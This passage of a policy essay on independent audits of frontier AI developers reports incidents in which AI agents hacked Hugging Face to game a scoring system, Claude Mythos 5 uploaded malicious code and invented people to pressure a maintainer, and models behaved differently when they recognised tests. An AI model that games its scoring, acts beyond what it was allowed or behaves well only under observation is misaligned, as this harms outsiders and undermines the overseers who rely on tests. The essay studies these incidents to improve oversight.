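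The investigation also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. OpenAI first reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the message board. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they believed the scoring system would reject an answer obtained by cheating, although OpenAI was not running such a check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the main motive.

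The terms of the investigation left large gaps:

| What the investigators could examine | What they could not examine |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 records of agents' actions, with the agents' written reasoning | The model responsible for most of the activity |
| The main message board | OpenAI's systems, except for data it handed over |
| The period from 26 June to 13 July | Message boards that agents had used in training since May, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
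| The agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration | How well OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes worked |

In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the rest came from an internal research model. OpenAI told the investigators that it had locked its own researchers out of that model too. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model under slightly different conditions to see what had caused its behaviour.

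OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited the investigators back twice and gave them 1,196 records from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. Wijk and colleagues write that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise their report. If the investigation had ended after the first two days, the same investigators would have given the public a less accurate account.

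OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report. METR took no payment, but it depends on good relations with AI companies for access. The investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting in outside investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about editing and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Fear of losing a client's fees can make an auditor cautious in the same way, so refusing payment removes only part of the conflict of interest.

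Commenters on the forum LessWrong were more critical of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One argued that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI had editorial control. Another objected that the investigators had used AI models to read the records, including one that had taken part in the attack. Using AI was hard to avoid because many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long. But the report describes a case in which an AI reader failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A second AI reader then wrote that the first may have been too harsh. The investigators found no sign that either reader was lying.

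Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Their report therefore does not verify OpenAI's account, though the two overlap.

Earlier checks missed the problem several times. OpenAI describes the main model as a research prototype it never intended to release, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have covered it. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training for about two months before the attack. OpenAI says its safeguards failed, but the outside investigators had no mandate to find out why.

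California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court may be able to go further than an invited investigator, because a judge can order a company to produce documents that the investigator could only ask for.

### Incidents in Anthropic's own records

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems. A testing partner had told the models they had no internet access, but had connected them to it by mistake.

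The search had missed some records, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and found no further case as serious. Anthropic found the January incident because of METR's request, before METR had investigated anything. This supports the suggestion by Brundage and colleagues that outside review can improve a developer's own checks, although here it improved the search for past failures and did not prevent them.

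Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence that the targets were real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

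Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. An outside auditor using the same tests would have had the same gap in coverage. Some of Anthropic's newer monitoring software would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it reads the model's reasoning, which led it to treat the target as simulated. Other safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products would have blocked the attack.

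METR will investigate all four incidents on better terms than it had at OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

### Two accounts of the same British test

Outside testers can make serious mistakes too. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. It left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

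In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer caught the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran and did not notice until its security team saw unusual network traffic on 28 July. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable, and that some of its instructions wrongly suggested that the task could not be done without breaking the rules. AISI, which tests models for the government, has asked METR, an outside organisation, to review the incident.

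Anthropic's first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely. On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of the model's behaviour. They had exchanged findings while working, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had not shared findings.

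The two organisations largely agreed about what had happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic considered the incident about as serious as the earlier one involving the code library. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 behaved worse than any other model they tested.

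AISI tested whether the model had misunderstood the situation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's notes on its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it still attacked every time they let it continue the task. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three of 25 runs.

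A model's answers about its own conduct can therefore be a poor guide to what it will do. An auditor who only interviewed Mythos 5 would have concluded that it could identify the limits. Most of the other models in the experiment also showed a gap between their answers and their conduct, though a smaller one.

Anthropic suggested that improved training may have helped newer Claude models do better, but AISI could not rule out that the models were behaving well because they recognised the test. Anthropic has more interest in the training explanation, since it implies that the company is solving the problem, but Anthropic also has evidence that AISI lacks. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate from the training. AISI's researchers say they don't know enough about how the models were trained to be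 confident about causes.

Each organisation also built simulated tests based on the recent incidents. The tests measured different actions, so their results are not directly comparable, but the contrast is still striking:

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
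| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |

Both tests show that the newer models behave better than Mythos 5, but the test by Anthropic, the developer, gave the more worrying result. Someone who saw only AISI's figures might think the problem was almost solved.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It becomes a problem for auditors if the model then behaves differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, then

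measured rate of misbehaviour = share of tests it does not recognise × rate of misbehaviour when it does not recognise a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 5% of tests, it will misbehave in 19% of all tests. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, it will misbehave in 1%, even though it is just as likely to misbehave in real use.

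AISI's results fit this pattern, though they don't prove it. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated scenarios and read their reasoning. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Claude models, which rarely or never delivered an attack, were much more likely to recognise the test. Their better behaviour could therefore come from better values, better detection of tests, or both.

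A model can also notice that its surroundings are fake without realising that someone is testing its conduct. The test may then overstate how badly the model would behave in real use, because a model may be willing to attack a target it believes is imaginary. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 89% of runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, which was true, so its rate against real targets could be lower.

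AISI recommends that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the target as simulated. Ignoring it would be a mistake because, in the July incidents, Mythos 5's output contained the same claim while it was attacking real people.

Evaluation awareness has already prevented one outside assessment. Anthropic gave Apollo early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before release. According to Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but it gave no formal assessment because it found that the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would reveal little without much more work. That same month, an early version of the same model broke into real systems in Anthropic's fourth incident, though nobody at either organisation knew about it at the time.

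Reading a model's reasoning reveals its suspicions only if the model writes them down. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that models behaved slightly differently depending on who they thought was asking, and were more cautious with employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their reasoning. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that such mentions are no longer visible in newer models. A model that rarely mentions suspicions may therefore have been fooled, or may have stopped mentioning what it notices.

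More realistic tests are one remedy. AISI built a set of scenarios that, according to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026), the tested models could not reliably tell from real use. Testers will need to replace such tests regularly as models improve. As with Volkswagen, making the tester more independent would not help by itself. The developer even has some advantages over an outside tester, such as records of real use and the ability to study the model's internal workings. Anthropic's analysis of those workings weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was sometimes less certain that it was in a simulation than it claimed.

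### Incidents that nobody had to look for

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents only because the companies disclosed them. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that supports a bill to create independent verifiers. Their argument is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face had also noticed the intrusion into its systems and could have disclosed it. But the companies that Claude attacked had apparently not traced the attacks to Anthropic, which itself overlooked them for months.

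Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Incident counts would be a bad way to rank developers, because a developer that never searched its records would have nothing to report.

Voluntary access also biases the findings, because outsiders chose few of the cases they studied. OpenAI set the dates for the Hugging Face investigation, and developers decide which unreleased models outsiders can test. The findings show that serious failures got past the developers' checks, but not how often developers' safety claims are wrong. Nobody, including the European Commission, routinely re-inspects a random sample of those claims.

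## Designing audits of frontier AI developers in light of the evidence

Audits of frontier AI developers will have to deal with the same seven kinds of failure seen in other compliance regimes. The table gives one finding for each kind of failure under each arrangement, with a blank where there is no clear example.

| Failure | Self-attestation | Assessor whom the organisation pays | Government inspection |
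|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The Cyber AB admitted that its own security self-assessments lacked rigour | 37% of surveyed defence contractors did not pass their first outside assessment | Danish tax auditors found undeclared income, some of it probably left out by mistake |
| Concealment | MORSECORP left a score of 104 on file for 11 months after learning that it was −142 | TÜV Rheinland missed PIP's use of industrial gel for over seven years | French health inspectors discovered PIP's gel in 2010 |
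| Scope gap | Georgia Tech allegedly scored an environment that held none of the Pentagon's data | Assessors apparently did not ask where Microsoft's unscreened staff were | Pentagon officials accepted a plan that did not mention Microsoft's engineers in China |
| Drift | Cloud providers let their inboxes for emergency messages lapse | | Most industrial sites in one study broke air pollution limits, but only 11% of the time, so a single visit would usually miss it |
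| Test-aware behaviour | | Testing services that carmakers paid passed Volkswagen's diesel cars in Europe | California's regulator passed two Volkswagens that polluted heavily on the road |
| Weak standard | A contractor can score 110 out of 110 and leave its production machines unprotected | Europe's old laboratory test passed cars that polluted heavily on motorways | |
| Captured checker | | Ordinary auditors in Gujarat passed about two pollution violations in three | FedRAMP approved GCC High despite its doubts, because agencies already used it |

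These are examples, not failure rates, so they don't provide a basis for ranking the three arrangements. They are more useful for matching remedies to problems. For example, changing how auditors are paid, as in Gujarat, addresses capture but not test-aware behaviour.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

Frontier AI developers have the same information advantage over outsiders as the companies in the table. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the people who carry out a developer's safety framework know far more about it than customers and governments do, and more than the developer's own board and most of its staff. The developer also benefits from a favourable assessment and usually chooses the assessor. The evidence on honest error and captured checkers should therefore apply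 fairly well to frontier AI developers.

There are far fewer frontier AI developers than defence contractors. By May 2025 only 12 companies had published a frontier AI safety framework, according to Homewood and colleagues, whereas about 100,000 defence contractors would have needed an outside assessment. A government could therefore afford to examine every frontier developer every year. But auditors will struggle to stay independent of so few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often worry once a single client provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its fees from each one.

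AI auditors also lack anything like the Pentagon's list of 110 requirements. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier model developers, reports that assessors' results are hard to compare because technical standards are lacking. Standards are hard to write because standards bodies take years to revise them, while AI abilities can change within months. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting auditors update the methods.

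If a developer changes its main model every month, a yearly audit examines one version in 12. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue for ongoing evaluation instead of occasional tests. Brundage and colleagues would base the frequency of each check on how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident as it happened, and monitor the behaviour of deployed models automatically. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer held. There is no agreement yet on how large a change to a model should trigger a new review.

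A frontier AI developer also has unusually good reasons to restrict outsiders' access to its secrets. Someone who copied a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards, which is a greater risk than someone copying a toaster's technical file to make toasters.

Harm from frontier AI could be too large for anyone to compensate, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power. The United States caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can obtain. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but it does not limit the damage. If a developer worth $500bn caused $5tn of harm, seizing everything it owned would recover a tenth of the loss. Penalties after the event can therefore do less for frontier AI than for defence contracting, and checks before a dangerous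 model is used matter more.

Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software had to detect one published routine, whereas a language model can pick up on many clues, including who seems to be asking. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce cautioned that random samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need tests to look for dangers that have not yet occurred, and samples of real use to check whether those tests were realistic.

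### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels differ largely in how much access the auditor has. An auditor with API access can send requests to a model and read its answers, much as a customer's software does. An auditor with "white-box" access can also study the model's internal workings. "Grey-box" access falls between the two.

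| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; records of past incidents; staff from across the company | Problems in anything they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
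| 3: High | Several years | White-box access to every model; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that involves compromised monitoring tools or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; checks on hardware; inspections at short notice by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

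A limited audit should catch some honest errors about the one system it covers. In a moderate audit, the auditors also repeat a sample of the developer's tests, which could expose cherry-picked results. They check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. But they assume that the developer is not actively deceiving them. TÜV Rheinland relied on much the same assumption about PIP.

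High and very high assurance deal better with concealment, scope gaps and drift, because auditors could look anywhere and would keep looking. But a model may still behave differently when it is being tested, even if auditors can study its internal workings. Access also doesn't make a weak standard stronger, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge developers against regulations and the industry's best practice as well as the developers' own policies.

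The scheme's weakest part may be its rules on who pays auditors. The developer may pay at the two levels below high, but someone else must pay at the high level and above. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that high assurance might be ready in early 2027 at best. Developers can realistically buy only the two lower levels before then, so the scheme protects least against capture where auditors will do most of their early work. There is no technical reason to delay independent payment until the high level, since a central fund could pay for a three-week audit as easily as for a three-year one.

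Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and call for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, each company is due to hire its own auditor by the same date.

Recent investigations do not exactly match any one level. METR's eight-week agreement with Anthropic is about as long as a limited audit, but it gives METR access to staff closer to that of a moderate audit.

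In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators deeper access to AI companies. As Krywko describes the plan, the evaluators would work inside the companies. At Anthropic, they would see about as much as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

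Chiodo agrees that auditors need access to people, because receiving a million documents can be as useless as receiving none. But he expects evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise the friends they make there. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Regularly replacing the evaluators would reduce this risk, but they would then leave just as they had come to understand the company's systems.

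Assessors can be blunter when they depend less on the developers they assess. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a contributor wrote that Redwood Research is not very dependent on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them. A business that sold only audits would not survive losing those relationships.

### Reviews of compliance with a developer's own framework

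Homewood and colleagues propose a narrower check, the compliance review, in which an outsider assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A separate adequacy review would assess whether the framework is good enough. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

An audit's value depends on how thorough the review is. In the minimal version, one of the four largest accounting firms reads material such as organisation charts, which show how the company intends to govern itself. The company announces that a review took place but need not publish the result, and it delays nothing, whatever the reviewer finds. This would add very little to self-attestation, since the public would learn only that a review had taken place.

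In the comprehensive version, the accountants work with technical experts and repeat the review every year. They read internal reports, interview staff and inspect the company's systems. The company publishes a summary, gives detailed results to key outsiders such as governments, and postpones certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.

The comprehensive reviewers would first translate the framework into a list of specific controls, then check each one. The list could settle disagreements about what the framework requires before a release depends on the answer. In the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, such a list would have committed OpenAI to one reading of its framework before the company knew which reading would suit the release.

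Frequent revisions like Anthropic's make a yearly review harder, because the reviewer would have to establish which version applied on each date. A developer could also avoid a violation by weakening a commitment it was about to break, so the reviewer should report any such change.

Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees did better work when they expected an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not mentioned to senior managers, but some may censor themselves for fear of embarrassing their employer. Private interviews and protection against retaliation would help, though colleagues on a small team may still be able to guess who spoke.

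### Outside assessors and internal auditors

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety processes but not replace them. It says assessors can check the developer's tests, run different tests of their own, or supply expertise the developer lacks, for example in biological weapons. Supplying expertise is valuable, but it isn't verification, because the assessor is helping to produce the work that needs checking.

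The Forum is right that internal teams know their systems best, but its recommendation to give assessors only the minimum information necessary is less convincing. The developer would normally decide what is necessary, and it may not know what an outsider would find significant. In the Hugging Face investigation, each return visit and each new batch of records led the investigators to revise their account.

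An internal audit team falls between these positions. It works for the company, usually reports to the board, and is separate from the people who build and release models. The Cyber AB's overgenerous self-assessments show why that separation is useful. An internal team can also check for drift every day without exposing the company's secrets.

Members of an internal audit team still depend on the company for their jobs. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit not independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. According to Stan, the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by the end of January. The teams' independence will depend largely on whether they report to that committee or to the managers who want to release the models.

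Outside auditors could get more from internal audit by repeating a random sample of its work, as the engineering colleges did with auditors' readings in Gujarat. If an internal team makes 200 checks in a year and wrongly passes ten, outsiders who repeat 40 checks chosen at random have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the company chooses the 40, the chance could be zero.

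### One claim checked in four ways

Under its framework, a developer might claim that it was monitoring a new model for dangerous behaviour before staff first used it for their own work. Outsiders cannot check this by testing the released product. Kierans and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight.

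In a hypothetical case, the developer states that it switched on the monitoring software on 28 February and that staff began using the model on 1 March. The manager who signs the statement doesn't know that one research team had been using an early version since 20 February, on computers that the software did not cover.

| Check | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | What the company claims and who answers for it | The early use, because the signer is unaware of it |
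| Document review | A completed release checklist, and perhaps meeting notes that mention results from before 1 March | Early use that nobody wrote down |
| Test with system access | Whether the software detects misbehaviour that the auditor has planted | Whether the software was running in February |
| Continuous logging | When the software started, and when each logged computer first ran the model | Computers outside the logging; whether the software detects anything |

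The document review provides weaker evidence than it appears to. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents show how a safeguard is meant to work, not how it actually works. A fully ticked checklist would therefore support the developer's claim even if the claim were false.

A test with system access has the opposite problem, because it measures how well the software works now, not how well it worked in February. It also needs a large sample. If the auditor plants 20 incidents and the software catches all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the software misses fewer than 14% of incidents of that kind.

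Logs are the best evidence of dates, provided that they cover every computer. Brundage and colleagues would check this by accounting for all the computing power that a company uses, to expose any unexplained use. This would reveal a long unlogged training run, but might miss a small team that used 0.1% of the company's computers.

Continuous logging also allows earlier intervention if someone reads the logs promptly. An automatic alert on 20 February could have stopped the team on its first day, whereas an auditor who discovers the events in April can only report them. But even all four checks together would not establish that monitoring made the model safe enough to use.

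### False reassurance

An audit may lead the public to trust a developer more than the audit justifies. In accounting, the clients of BF Borgers could all say they had an independent auditor, even though the firm invented its audit records. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk and the harms that most affect people. Such a system could "do more to protect AI companies than people", for instance if a company used a narrow assessment to deflect criticism.

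Loose language makes this worse. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) observes that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, although the words can describe very different work. An auditor might conclude only that three weeks of tests through an API produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but a headline may then report that the model passed a safety audit.

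Auditors can limit the damage by stating the level of assurance, what they did not examine and why, and when the conclusion expires. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. A refusal would then count against the company, whereas at present it usually just shortens the report. But these disclosures help only people who read them, so a regulator deciding whether a developer has complied should not treat every audit as equivalent.

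### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

The Center for Democracy & Technology cites New York City's Local Law 144 as an example of an audit requirement with too narrow a scope. The law, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use it must have an independent auditor test the software for race and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results and notify applicants.

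Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt as long as human managers play the main role in decisions.

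For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audits (about 5%) and 13 notices. An employer with no audit might not use the software, might have judged itself exempt, or might be ignoring the rules. The study calls this "null compliance". Nobody could calculate a violation rate without seeing how each employer makes its decisions.

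Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, so if software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A common rule of thumb treats ratios below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

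The standard is weak too. An employer must publish the ratio but does not have to reach any particular figure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the software and what evidence to collect. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises official guidance that appears to let auditors merge data from different jobs and employers. An invented example shows how much this can hide:

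| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Office | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The software disadvantages women in one job and men in the other, but the combined figures for women and men are equal. An honest auditor following the guidance could report that nothing was wrong.

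Government enforcement did not make up for these gaps. New York State's comptroller audited the city's enforcement and judged it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The city relied on complaints and received two in two years. Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, so they are unlikely to complain.

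California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it uses revenue and computing power to define which developers it covers. But each developer still uses its own tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in its framework. An auditor should get a list of every model the developer has trained or used, with the reasons for treating any of them as low-risk, and should examine some of the low-risk models. An auditor who sees only the models the developer considers dangerous can't check the most important decision, which is how the developer classified its models in the first place.

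### Auditors, secrets and cost

Few organisations can audit a frontier developer well. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. Many people who do understand it own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, and make other members of the team disclose theirs. They would also train academics, and let recent employees of AI companies do limited technical work under an independent lead auditor.

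The shortage of auditors is much smaller than CMMC's. If a dozen developers each needed 20 auditors, the whole industry would need 240. Finding that many suitable people will be hard, but a government could plausibly fund and train them within a few years. It would also have to address legal liability, because an auditor with modest fees could face ruinous claims if a model it approved did great harm, and might sensibly refuse to examine the most dangerous models.

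Each additional auditor is another person who could leak or steal something. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is only about 12 a year across all public companies, and "third parties" covers far more than auditors, so the figure is not evidence that auditors are especially dangerous. However, a single theft of model weights could matter more than all 247 incidents combined.

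Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by having auditors work on the premises, on monitored computers, and by splitting sensitive information among them. Companies negotiating a merger already use similar arrangements. An auditor who tests a model through an API never receives the weights. Deeper access raises the risk, so anyone proposing white-box access has to justify it by the failures it would catch. Auditors may also find security weaknesses before thieves do. Anthropic already has outside certification of its information security, which suggests that developers can let auditors in when they see a benefit.

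Cost is the weakest objection to audits of the largest developers. A yearly bill of $5m would be 0.025% of revenue for a company that takes in $20bn, though Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. Staff time and delay probably matter more, because engineers have to answer questions, lawyers have to review documents, and a release may have to wait. Some of this burden is the same for a small company as for a large one, as it was under Sarbanes-Oxley, so extending the requirement to small developers could give the largest ones an advantage over them.

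### Checking against a weak standard

A developer that promises little will easily pass a compliance review. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts beneath formal compliance. Stricter checks on the formal procedures would not have removed that habit, and might have strengthened it by giving managers more paperwork to point to.

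In an adequacy review, reviewers judge whether a developer's safeguards would work. They could compare the developer's framework with other developers' frameworks, with the law and with what went wrong in recent incidents. The standards that California plans to develop under SB 813 could eventually give them a firmer benchmark. Reviewers could also try to defeat a safeguard themselves, as an attacker would. If they succeeded, they would not need an agreed standard to know that it had failed.

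None of this establishes how much risk is acceptable, and experts may disagree about whether a safeguard that survived their attacks is good enough. That is a reason for audit reports to give separate opinions on whether a safeguard was operating and whether it is adequate. An auditor with the logs can say confidently whether the monitoring software was running on 1 March, but whether monitoring is enough for a model that can break into other companies' computers is a judgement. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If two competent teams disagree about a safeguard, the officials who decide on a release should hear from both.
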